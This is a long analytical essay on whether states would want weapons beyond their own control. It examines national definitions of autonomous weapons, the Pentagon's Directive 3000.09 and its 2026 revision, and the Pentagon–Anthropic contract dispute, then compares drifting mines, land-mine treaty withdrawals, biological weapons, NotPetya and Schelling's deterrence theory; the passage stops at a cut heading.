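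An accident with an autonomous weapon can harm the state that uses it even if no war follows. In June 2026 Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a planned change to American rules on autonomous weapons. He was concerned about the risks to American troops, allies and partners (Gallego 2026). According to his office, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed the danger that adversaries would cause or exploit incidents with these weapons to undermine American basing and overflight rights. The United States fights from other countries' airfields, so if a weapon killed the hosts' citizens, it could lose more than it gained in battle.

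But some governments do not want to look restrained, because a threat may be more believable if they cannot call it off. Automatic nuclear retaliation is based on this logic. Fear of an unwanted war is therefore a good reason to keep control of a weapon meant for fighting, but a less certain reason to keep control of a weapon meant to deter.

### Officers who must answer, and rulers who must be obeyed

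Commanders have a personal reason to reject weapons whose behaviour they cannot predict if their army could put them on trial or remove them from command over an attack that a machine had planned.

Officers who expect to be blamed for what a weapon does will want to control it, but they may prefer a weapon beyond their control if it lets them escape blame. *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), published by PAX, collects European governments' statements on such weapons. Norway warned of situations "in which no one could be held responsible". The Holy See thought users would find it "easy and tempting" to blame technical malfunctions, and that some might then take less care over civilian deaths. Whether officers expect blame depends on their army's courts and habits, so accountability restrains only states that already enforce it.

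Fear of disobedience may be the most widely shared of these motives, because it is strongest in governments that answer to nobody. Rulers who fear a coup watch their generals closely and divide their forces so that no single general commands them all. Such a ruler would be very unlikely to arm a machine that might ignore an order to stand down.

A ruler who fears disobedience has reason to reject machines that follow their own rules, but might still want obedient ones in place of soldiers, including machines that attack without any officer's involvement. Soldiers can mutiny, change sides or refuse to fire on a crowd, and a machine that did exactly what the ruler ordered would do none of these things. The ruler would keep control, but far fewer people would share it.

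The two Dutch bodies could not see why anyone would want a machine to take over the higher levels of command, but there is one report of an arms executive who apparently could. Ford (2020), in *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, wrote that a senior executive at one of China's largest defence companies expected artificial intelligence to be the "brain" of future warfare, with an "AI cluster" taking over from humans in the national command structure. Christopher Ford was then the American assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, and had good reason to present China's plans as alarming. The executive also had something to sell, and his or her views were not necessarily government policy.

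### British and French definitions

Britain and France have both described autonomous weapons in terms that make them sound remote or unattractive. Britain did so by requiring them to be highly intelligent. Under a 2011 doctrine note, quoted by Kayser and Denk, autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need "the same level of situational understanding as a human". Systems that only followed rules, however elaborate, counted as *automated*.

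In 2017, Britain dropped self-awareness from its definition of an autonomous system. *Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2* defined such a system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The system would use that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to choose among several courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control, although these may be present". Its overall activity would be predictable, but individual actions might not be. Based on these definitions, Britain held that lethal autonomous weapons "do not, and may never, exist", and that the international discussion should not include existing highly automated weapons.

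This is a forecast about technology, so it does little to support the Dutch claim about motive. Armies spend years teaching junior officers to understand what a commander is trying to achieve and to act on it when orders no longer fit the situation. Many governments might want a machine that could do the same, because it would be very useful and, under the British wording, people might be supervising it the whole time.

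In *Characterization of a LAWS*, a paper for the CCW talks, France described lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as "implying a total absence of human supervision", and emphasized that they would have no communication or control link to the military chain of command. Such a weapon would probably learn on its own, and could select targets independently of the criteria its programmers had set. France excluded remotely operated weapons, supervised weapons and "existing automatic systems" from this definition.

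The arguments from self-interest are strongest against the French weapon, because its owner could not redirect it, order it to stop or even find out what it had done. Italy used almost the same terms as the two Dutch bodies to describe similar weapons, which would act on "their own learning and rules" and be "entirely beyond human control".

American officials have reached a similar position by a different argument. Ford complained that campaigners had built their case around Skynet, the rogue artificial intelligence of the *Terminator* films, and asked of such killer robots, "who wouldn't be opposed to them?" But he thought lethal autonomy might be "quite defensible and appropriate" in some situations, such as a tank battle in the desert, an air battle over a front line with no civilians, or a duel between underwater vehicles. He also suggested that human judgment during a weapon's development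 and deployment may often matter more legally than control at any given moment, which is close to the Dutch idea of the wider loop.

### The threshold problem

The more human-like a weapon must be to count as beyond human control, the safer it is to say that no state will build one, but the fewer real weapons that claim covers. A convenient test of a definition is whether it includes the Harpy, which searches for radars that fit preset criteria and cannot be recalled.

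| Definition | What a weapon must do to count as autonomous | Is the Harpy autonomous? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2011 | Understand its situation as well as a human | No |
| Britain, 2017 | Understand higher-level intent and choose how to carry it out | No |
| France, quoted in 2017 | Operate with no link to the chain of command and select targets outside its programmed criteria | No |
| Italy, quoted in 2017 | Decide by rules it has learned, independently of its programming | No |
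| United States, 2023 | Select and engage targets without further intervention once activated | Yes |

A government that used the British definition could buy Harpies without breaking a promise never to build autonomous weapons. Under the American definition, the claim that no state would want such a weapon is false, because several states have bought Harpies.

A government can use a high definition honestly. Britain wanted to separate machines that follow rules from machines that might someday do more, and a Harpy does differ from a machine that decides the purpose of a war. But a high definition becomes misleading when a government uses it to reassure people who are worried about the weapons covered by the low one. If a minister tells parliament "we have no plans for autonomous weapons", members need to ask which definition the minister is using.

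A third kind of weapon falls between these two, though none of these governments described it separately. People would still choose where and when it operates, but it would learn after release which objects to treat as targets. It need not understand anybody's intent, and it might keep a working link. A state might want such a weapon because enemies change their vehicles and camouflage, which would soon make fixed targeting criteria out of date. Self-interest gives a state reason to be careful with this kind of weapon but doesn't clearly rule it out.

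### What the Pentagon requires of its own weapons

A state's instructions to its engineers and commanders are better evidence of what it wants than its statements to a conference, because money and careers depend on the instructions. The most detailed public example is American. By 2009 weapon designers were asking the Department of Defense how much autonomy it would allow. The department answered in November 2012 with Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), and replaced it in January 2023 with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

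The aim in both versions is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to *unintended engagements*, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit. In 2012 the department also wanted to minimise "loss of control of the system". In the main policy paragraphs it added "to unauthorized parties", so there it meant an enemy hacking or capturing the weapon. Elsewhere the phrase appears without those words and could include a weapon that nobody controls. The 2023 version drops the phrase and refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The definition of failure still covers the broader worry, because it includes software errors, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

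The 2023 version places these main obligations on the department:

- Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain further input from an operator. The 2012 version mentioned only time.
- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour.
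- Operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.
- Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three again before it enters service.

Weapons that use artificial intelligence must also meet five ethical principles that the department adopted in February 2020. One of them, *governable*, requires engineers to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

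A machine that set its own military objective probably could not satisfy these rules, because nobody could check that its attacks stayed within the commander's intentions if the commander had formed none. The Pentagon's own requirements therefore support the Dutch claim in this extreme case.

### Where the directive leaves discretion

The department does not define "appropriate" levels of judgment. CNAS wrote that the 2012 version did not require a human in or on the loop, as some readers had thought. It said the document set broad policies and a procedure for senior leaders to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including fully autonomous weapons. The 2023 definition likewise includes weapons that operators can override but is not limited to them.

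"Minimise" is also less strict than it sounds. The glossary defines it as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department rejects the interpretation that the safest weapon is one that never fires. That is reasonable, since any army has to accept some risk of error. But the acceptable level may rise when the mission is urgent, and the people who judge the risk also want the mission to succeed.

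The Department of Defense's deactivation rules also don't specify when or how an operator must be able to deactivate a weapon. A timer that ends the search might be enough for a munition with no data link. The *governable* principle looks stricter because it applies to deployed systems, but it covers only AI capabilities, and a weapon that matches radar signals against a fixed list may not count as AI.

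Some weapons need no senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt if they select only objects, not people, as targets. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected, is exempt if the department does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 version drops that exclusion, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every such weapon.

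The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what the department intends. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An army could move such a weapon from one category to the other without changing its hardware. Combatant commanders need specific approval to do this, so the safeguard is an order that works as long as people obey it and nobody senior withdraws it.

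A technical safeguard from 2012 required designers of unmanned platforms with semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that a platform would not select new targets by itself if it lost contact with its operator. The corresponding paragraph from 2023 does not contain this rule.

Human Rights Watch (2023) said that the 2023 version did not radically change the original. It thought the new version showed that the Pentagon was serious about having policies, but called it an inadequate response to the risks. Experts similarly told Breaking Defense that it put no major new limits on the development of autonomous weapons, but they were more enthusiastic and welcomed its clearer procedure, which included a flowchart and a new working group.

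### Does a stated lack of interest bind anyone?

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) recorded that Canada had "no plans to ever acquire" fully autonomous weapons, but a later government can change those plans. China called for a ban on such weapons in April 2018, then explained that it meant a ban only on their use, not on their development or production. A state that develops and stockpiles a weapon while opposing its use can still decide to use it later.

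Unlike a diplomatic statement, Directive 3000.09 binds the organisations within the Department of Defense, but the department can rewrite it. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the department to do so. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI. Gallego's letter responded to this "compressed" schedule, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. He asked what would protect troops if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

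The 90-day period ended on 3 September. Officials were still revising the directive after UN talks that month, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that recounts Washington Post reporting.

The Pentagon's interest in autonomous systems appears to be growing. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg obtained. According to the doctrine, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike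 targets autonomously. This is compatible with the doctrine's statement about future needs, since the official was describing current practice. Together, the two statements suggest that the department does not want such systems for their own sake but might accept them to keep up with adversaries.

Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it should begin operating by October 2027 and would build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. Most such weapons could have a human operator, so the new command is not evidence that anyone wants to give up control. But the cost of a data link was one reason LOCAAS lacked one, and a command that must save money on every munition will face the same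 choice repeatedly.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, concerned a limit that the Pentagon could not rewrite by itself. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told the department to adopt a policy requiring suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took the order to imply that the department would also reassess its earlier restraints.

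Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Arms Control Today called "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic does not establish that the Pentagon wanted uncontrollable weapons and that Anthropic stood in the way. "Any lawful use" is a demand for discretion, and a government can want discretion over a weapon it has no plans to build. Few defence ministries would want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its products may support, whether the product is software or ammunition. States are wary of a contractor with a veto out of the same self-interest that should make them wary of a machine they cannot command.

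Limiting the Pentagon to "any lawful use" would still allow an autonomous weapon that its lawyers had approved. Neither version of Directive 3000.09 prohibits autonomous weapons as a class, and Ford argued in 2020 that existing legal reviews could deal with them case by case. The Pentagon's assurance that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously describes a practice, which a new policy could end. Anthropic's safeguard would have made part of that practice a condition of supply, so the Pentagon would have needed the company's agreement to change that part.

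## Have states released weapons whose effects they could not contain?

Navies have used drifting mines even though the mines can sink their own ships. The self-interest that makes states wary of uncontrollable machines did not stop them. Mines, germs and self-spreading software are far simpler than a machine that sets its own military objective, but governments have had to decide whether to use all three knowing that they might harm people nobody meant to attack. A loitering munition that nobody can recall destroys itself in one attack, whereas a minefield can go on killing after the war is over, and an epidemic or a computer worm can grow.

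The two Dutch bodies doubted only that a state would want to lose control of a weapon. For each of these weapons, it therefore matters whether the government wanted the loss of control, accepted it or failed to foresee it.

### How a contact mine finds a victim

A contact mine explodes when a vessel touches it, whether that vessel is a warship or a ferry. An anchor on the seabed usually holds the mine below the surface. The navy chooses where to lay the mine but cannot control which vessel hits it, or whether that happens the next morning or years later.

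Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a workshop held with the Royal Navy and the US Naval War College, describes the main types of naval mine. Moored mines are typically limited to water less than 200 metres deep. Drifting mines have no anchor, so they work at any depth, but currents and weather carry them and the state that laid them typically has no control over them. They are the most likely to hit an unintended target, including one of that state's own ships. More advanced mines rest on the seabed and respond to the magnetic field, noise or pressure of a passing ship. Navies can disarm these by remote signal or program them to destroy themselves, but rarely fit remote control to the cheaper contact mines.

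Navies want mines to work without an operator, so that a minefield can close a channel day and night with no crew present. Its usual purpose is to keep the enemy out of an area rather than to sink ships. Navies do not, however, want mines to choose their victims blindly. The US Navy paid for the CAPTOR, a mine that attacked only submarines, and would have had no reason to do so if it had valued indiscriminate sinking.

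### The one-hour rule of 1907

Governments knew about the danger by 1907. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, thousands of mines lay around Russia's eastern ports. Both fleets suffered heavy losses, and the mines kept damaging merchant ships after the war. Neutral China complained that unanchored mines had killed 500 to 600 of its nationals.

At the Hague peace conference of 1907, Britain tried and failed to persuade Germany and Russia to give up mines, according to an article published by the Naval Submarine League, an American association. Chatham House describes a wider split, in which the dominant naval powers wanted a ban, above all on unanchored mines, while the rising ones wanted to keep mines for blockades and for slowing a pursuer. The delegates compromised on Hague Convention VIII and conceded in its preamble that "the existing position of affairs makes it impossible to forbid"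 automatic contact mines.

Article I, as reproduced by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, forbids states to lay unanchored contact mines unless these become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed. According to Chatham House, the one-hour limit gave a fleeing warship time to get away behind its mines and protected merchant ships that came along later.

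The one-hour limit starts when the crew loses control of the mine. A crew could therefore hold a mine on a line all afternoon without breaking the rule, as long as the mine became harmless within an hour of their letting go. *Damn the Torpedoes!*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, instead counts the hour from the moment of laying.

The one-hour limit is an early example of control applied before launch, and a rough calculation shows how much it could achieve. A two-knot current carries a mine 3.7 km in an hour and 89 km in a day. If nobody knows which way the current will run, the mine could be anywhere in an area of about 43 km² after an hour and about 25,000 km² after a day. The area grows with the square of the time, so a day's drift makes it 576 times as large. The limit does not make the mine more discriminating, and a fishing boat that hits one after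 forty minutes will still sink.

It is hard to measure how far states obeyed the convention, because it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. Under Article VII, it bound its members only if every belligerent had joined. The treaty register in the Dutch government's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines* suggests that Bulgaria signed but never ratified, so its entry into the First World War in 1915 would by itself have released all the others. Article VI set no deadline for states that did not yet have suitable mines, requiring only that they convert their stocks "as soon as possible". Belligerents promised only to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and to warn shipping once military needs allowed.

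Baron Marschall von Bieberstein, the German delegate, told the 1907 conference that conscience, good sense and a sense of duty to humanity would be the surest guides for sailors. In September 1914, reports from neutral Italy said that floating mines had destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. The Italian government blamed Austria-Hungary and accused it of violating the convention, which Austria-Hungary had ratified in 1909. The mines may have torn loose from their anchors, so the incident does not prove that the Austrians laid drifting mines on purpose. But an anchored mine that complied with Article I would have become harmless when its cable broke. Levie (1972) argued in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that the mining campaigns of both world wars amply showed how inadequate the 1907 rules were.

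The convention influenced customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. In *Beyond Hague VIII*, Letts (2014) lists a principle from a manual of naval law that belligerents must keep some control over the mines they lay or be able to make them safe if they lose control. They must also give notice of minefields and record where they are. In *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*, Pedrozo (2024) considers armed, free-floating contact mines unlawful because nobody can direct them at a military objective. He adds that the mines observed in the Black Sea, where Russia and Ukraine are at war, appear to be moored or floating contact mines, the type the 1907 delegates were trying to restrain.

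Navies accepted the loss of control that came with sea mines. They had seen drifting mines damage their own fleets and neutral shipping, but the rising naval powers still refused to give mines up.

### Iran's missing mines

A recent case is harder to classify. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian small boats laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. American officials said in April that Iran might not have recorded every mine's position and had laid some in ways that let them drift, according to ABP Live's *Iran ‘Loses Track’ Of Mines Planted Under Hormuz, Reopening Delayed*, which relays a New York Times report. President Trump had made a ceasefire conditional on the reopening of the strait. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, promised to open it "with due consideration of technical limitations", which the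 officials took to mean the mines. They also thought that neither side could remove all the mines quickly, according to The Indian Express' *Iran ‘unable to locate’ some mines in Strait of Hormuz*.

An interim peace deal in June made Iran responsible for removing the mines. That month the UN's International Maritime Organization estimated that there were 80 mines in the strait's shipping lanes, according to Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). Pakistan, which coordinates navigational warnings in the area, had also reported a mine near Oman, on a route that the US Navy had called clear. In August the American commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, announced that his forces had cleared the international lanes. American allies believed that Iran had laid 80 to 150 mines and privately doubted that his forces had found them all, according to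 Hindustan Times' *US says Iranian mines cleared from Strait of Hormuz*. American forces had swept more than 200 mine-like objects and found that only 11 were mines, according to an Axios report relayed in Vesti Kavkaza's *US finds just 11 mines in Hormuz*.

The story that Iran lost track of its mines comes from officials of a country at war with it, and the gap between the figures of 11 and 150 suggests that outsiders knew little about what was in the water. If the story is true, Iran wanted to close the strait but probably did not mean to lose track of the mines. Crews working from small boats under air attack may have had no time to keep records.

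The missing records would still have weakened Iran's position in the negotiations, where a strait that it could open or close at will was more useful than one that it could only close. But mines that nobody can find also frighten shipowners, which suited Iran at other times. Stickings and Watkins (2026) report in *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* that by November the Revolutionary Guards were claiming almost daily that ships had struck mines, and that naval experts suspected exaggeration.

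### Land mines, banned and taken back

The 1997 Ottawa Convention goes further on land than the 1907 rule did at sea. It bans the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). It makes no exception for mines that switch themselves off. A timer shortens the period of danger, but until it runs out, a farmer can set off the mine as easily as a soldier can. The governments that joined therefore rejected the 1907 compromise, which accepted a time limit in place of any other control.

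The ban on anti-personnel mines doesn't cover mines meant for vehicles, and China, Russia and the United States did not join it (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Russia's western neighbours did, from Lithuania in 2003 to Finland and Poland in 2012.

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced that their countries would leave the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that they had to consider every measure that might strengthen deterrence and defence, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*. Finland followed and gave formal notice on 10 July. The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, gave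 the dates for Finland and Poland as 10 January and 20 February 2026. Abramson calls the five departures the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

MAG acknowledged that the five had legitimate fears but objected to the indiscriminate harm such mines cause. In *Undermining a Landmark Landmine Convention*, Stohl described the first four announcements as eroding a global norm about thirty years old.

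The five governments knew the danger of anti-personnel mines. Each had belonged for more than a decade to a treaty that bans them because they kill people nobody meant to kill. A mine can go off whether a soldier or a child steps on it. Mines laid to stop an invader also usually lie on the defender's own soil, so the person who steps on one years later may well be a citizen of the country that laid it. The governments judged this risk smaller than the risk from Russia, and they accepted it to have an obstacle that would slow an invasion.

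A state can withdraw from the Ottawa Convention without laying any mines. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* says only that leaving makes it possible to start planning for the return of these mines. But Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that Finland and Lithuania were preparing to manufacture them. Planning and manufacture are evidence of what a state wants, even if nobody ever lays the mines.

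### The American renunciation of 1969

Biological weapons are the best example of a government giving up a weapon and citing uncontrollable effects as a reason. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce them and destroy its stockpile. He said germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. The decision followed a review lasting more than six months, the first in over fifteen years. Participants included the State and Defense Departments, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the intelligence services.

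Nixon's decision supports the Dutch view less strongly than it appears to. The United States got rid of its biological weapons after concluding that nobody could control their effects, but it had already developed and stockpiled them. Under the military doctrine of the time, the stockpile was there to deter a biological attack and to answer one if deterrence failed. People knew long before 1969 that epidemics spread, and Nixon's predecessors had accepted that hazard for the sake of deterrence.

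It is also unclear how much the fear of uncontrollable effects influenced Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Power (2003) says in a newspaper column, *Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, that Nixon privately thought the weapons had little military use for the United States, and that the announcement was meant to placate a public angry about Vietnam. A column written three decades later is weak evidence of a president's private thoughts, but the suggestion is plausible because the United States could retaliate with its large nuclear arsenal and gave up little by destroying a weapon that its commanders could not aim reliably.

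The same announcement treated chemical weapons differently. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the order behind the announcement, published by the Office of the Historian, the administration renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons but kept chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. The renunciation did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides. The administration thus kept a weapon it could not fully control, since gas can blow back on the army that releases it. But gas thins out as it travels, while an infection from the biological weapons the administration gave up might multiply without limit.

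That fits both explanations, because the weapon that was harder to contain was also, if Power is right, less useful. The two reasons are connected, since commanders have little use for a weapon if they cannot predict whom it will kill. A government with fewer ways to deter an attack, or less concern about where a disease might spread, could have reached the opposite decision on the same evidence.

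### NotPetya

In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled computers across Ukraine and quickly spread around the world. In February 2018 Tariq Ahmad, the British minister responsible for cyber security, blamed the Russian military, DW reported. The White House did the same within hours, calling NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history, part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine, and "reckless and indiscriminate". Russia rejected the accusation.

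The White House put the damage from NotPetya at billions of dollars across Europe, Asia and the Americas. A lower press estimate put the cost to companies at more than $1.2 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost $300 million, and the malware also hit the American food company Mondelez and government computers in several countries, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Reckitt Benckiser, a British maker of household goods, had trouble with production and shipping for up to two months.

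Axios also cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage occurred in Ukraine. If so, the attackers mostly hit the country that the White House says they were targeting. The estimate doesn't show whether they foresaw the spread and went ahead anyway, or misjudged how tightly Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of the world. They may even have welcomed some damage to foreign firms, as a warning against doing business in Ukraine. It is hard to believe that they misjudged the spread entirely, because anyone who releases self-copying software in a country full of international companies has reason to expect that some of it will get out. "Reckless" is probably the right word for the attackers, in the sense that they accepted the risk of wider harm but did not seek it.

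If the American and British attribution is correct, a state released software less than two years after the Dutch report came out that did far more collateral damage than the report's hypothetical virus.

### Weapons without aims

In each of these cases, people gave up a different kind of control than they would give up to a machine that set its own objective.

| Weapon | What people still chose | What they gave up |
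|---|---|---|
| Moored contact mine | The purpose and the place | Which vessel hits it, and when |
| Drifting contact mine | The purpose and the point of release | Where it goes, which vessel hits it, and when |
| Contagious biological weapon | The purpose and the first target | How far the disease spreads, to whom, and for how long |
| NotPetya, on the American account | The purpose and the main country attacked | Which networks elsewhere it reached |
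| Fully autonomous weapon, as described in 2015 | Whether to build it and switch it on | The objective, the time and the place |

Mines and germs have no aims. NotPetya spread by following instructions that people had written, unlike an AI agent that planned its own intrusions. The two Dutch bodies wrote about a machine that runs the whole targeting process, so none of these weapons is a counterexample to their claim.

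States have knowingly released weapons they could not control. Once a drifting mine is in the water, the people who released it cannot predict where it will go, limit what it hits or stop it. Navies used such mines even after the results were widely known.

No government in these cases demonstrably sought uncontrolled effects for their own sake. A defender of the broader version could therefore say that navies did not want the drift and merely put up with it, and on this evidence that is correct. But this reading makes the claim much less useful. The weapons that sank fishermen in the Adriatic were no less dangerous because the navy regretted losing control of them, and a parliament that asks whether such weapons will appear needs to know what governments will tolerate.

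There is still a good reason to treat the narrow claim as the safer one: a mine can remain useful after its navy loses control of it. A mine whose position nobody remembers still closes the channel, as the navy intended, whereas a machine that picked its own objective might close a different channel or none.

The Hormuz case complicates this distinction. A mine keeps working even if the government that laid it changes its aims during the war. If Iran did lose track of its mines, they could have kept the strait dangerous after Iran had agreed to open it. A weapon with no purpose of its own can therefore defeat its owner's purpose, because the owner may be unable to stop it when that purpose changes. Governments have continued to buy mines despite knowing this for more than a century.

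The amount of control a weapon allows does not by itself explain which weapons states gave up. The United States renounced biological weapons, which could have come back to harm its own people and which its president may have thought useless. Five European states reclaimed the right to use land mines, which could maim their own citizens, because they feared Russia and thought the mines would help. These states decided based on how useful the weapon seemed against the danger they faced at the time. A government that feared for its survival might judge a fully autonomous weapon the same way, and ask how likely it was to fight the invader before asking whether anyone could stop it.

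## Could a state gain by putting a weapon beyond its own control?

A navy that uses drifting mines accepts losing control of them to gain something else. Theorists of nuclear deterrence described a case in which the loss of control is itself the advantage. An enemy may ignore a threat because it expects the people who made it to back down, but they cannot back down if nobody can stop the weapon. A state might therefore want a weapon beyond its control. The two Dutch bodies that said they saw no reason to want one did not consider this reason.

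### Threats that nobody would want to carry out

The standard account comes from *The Strategy of Conflict* by the American economist Thomas Schelling, first published in 1960. Schelling (1980) noted that a threat, unlike a promise, has to be carried out when it fails. Once an attack has happened, punishing the enemy can no longer prevent it and usually hurts both sides. An enemy who works this out in advance has little reason to fear the threat. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) likewise argued that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out is harmful to the side that made them, or even irrational.

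Soviet leaders faced this problem. For years they announced that they would answer a single nuclear strike with their full arsenal. General Andrian Danilevich, who had directed the writing of the Soviet General Staff's main text on strategy, later admitted that the announcements were propaganda. If the United States had made such a strike, he said, "we would have gathered together to discuss what to do". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon that drew on conversations with former Soviet officials, includes his interview.

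Schelling's remedy is *commitment*. The threatener arranges matters beforehand so that it will have to carry out the threat, or will clearly want to. His example was the American troops in Europe, who served as a "trip wire". Because they were in the way, a Soviet invasion would bring the United States into the war, whatever Moscow believed about American wishes. A machine that retaliates automatically takes the idea further, because it leaves nobody who could reconsider.

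### The gain from tying one's own hands

Suppose an attacker gains 10 if the victim does not retaliate and loses 100 if it does. The victim loses 100 in the attack and another 10 if it retaliates, because retaliation makes the war worse.

| Outcome | Attacker | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, retaliation | −100 | −110 |

If a state is attacked, its leaders get −100 if they hold back and −110 if they retaliate, so they hold back. The attacker foresees this and attacks, expecting to gain 10. If the state instead has a machine that always retaliates, the attacker gets −100 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't, so it doesn't attack. The state then gets 0 instead of −100 because it gave up the option of holding back, which it would have wanted after an attack.

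But the machine does not have to be certain to fire to deter an attack. If it fires with probability *p*, the attacker's expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is negative once *p* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Schelling gave the general formula. If the enemy's gain is 1 and its loss is *X*, a threat works once its probability exceeds 1/(1 + *X*). In this example, *X* is 10.

This result weakens the case for the machine. To attack a state without one, the attacker must be at least 91% sure that the victim's leaders will not retaliate. Leaders who have just lost a city may retaliate out of fury or confusion, or may have left standing orders to do so with a submarine captain. A one-in-ten chance of any of this is enough to deter the attacker, even if the state has not built the machine.

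### Leaving something to chance

Schelling thought that much real deterrence worked this way. Normally a state has to threaten that it *will* act, because saying it *may* act admits that it can still choose not to. He made an exception for threats where "the final decision is not altogether under the threatener's control". A limited war in Europe might grow into a nuclear one through panic, a false alarm or a misunderstanding, even if both governments tried to prevent it. The Soviet Union therefore had reason to be careful even if it was sure that no American president would choose a nuclear war.

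A threat of this kind also remains credible even after an enemy ignores it without consequence. Getting away with a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe gives the enemy no more reason to think the next attempt is safe, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't make the next round safer. When an enemy calls an ordinary bluff, by contrast, it learns that the threat was empty.

Schelling gives the example of a driver who picks up a hitchhiker, who then pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker would not believe a verbal threat to speed, so the driver has to create the danger first. The danger must also be small enough for the driver to bear until the hitchhiker gives in.

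Schelling listed "headstrong allies and collaborators" among the things that make a crisis seem harder to control, and autonomous weapons could have the same effect. A government might station them at a disputed border precisely because nobody could be sure what they would do if the other side advanced. Of all the motives in deterrence theory, this comes closest to a reason for wanting a machine that its owner cannot fully predict.

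Deterrence still requires the danger to rise predictably when the enemy advances and fall when it withdraws, or the enemy gains nothing by giving in. A machine that set its own military objective might attack a neighbour that had done everything asked of it. Deterrence therefore gives a state a reason to want a weapon that nobody can stop, but also a reason to avoid the fully autonomous weapon described in the Dutch report. An automatic retaliator follows a rule that people wrote, and they remain in the wider loop because they chose its targets and what would trigger it.

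### The price of a false alarm

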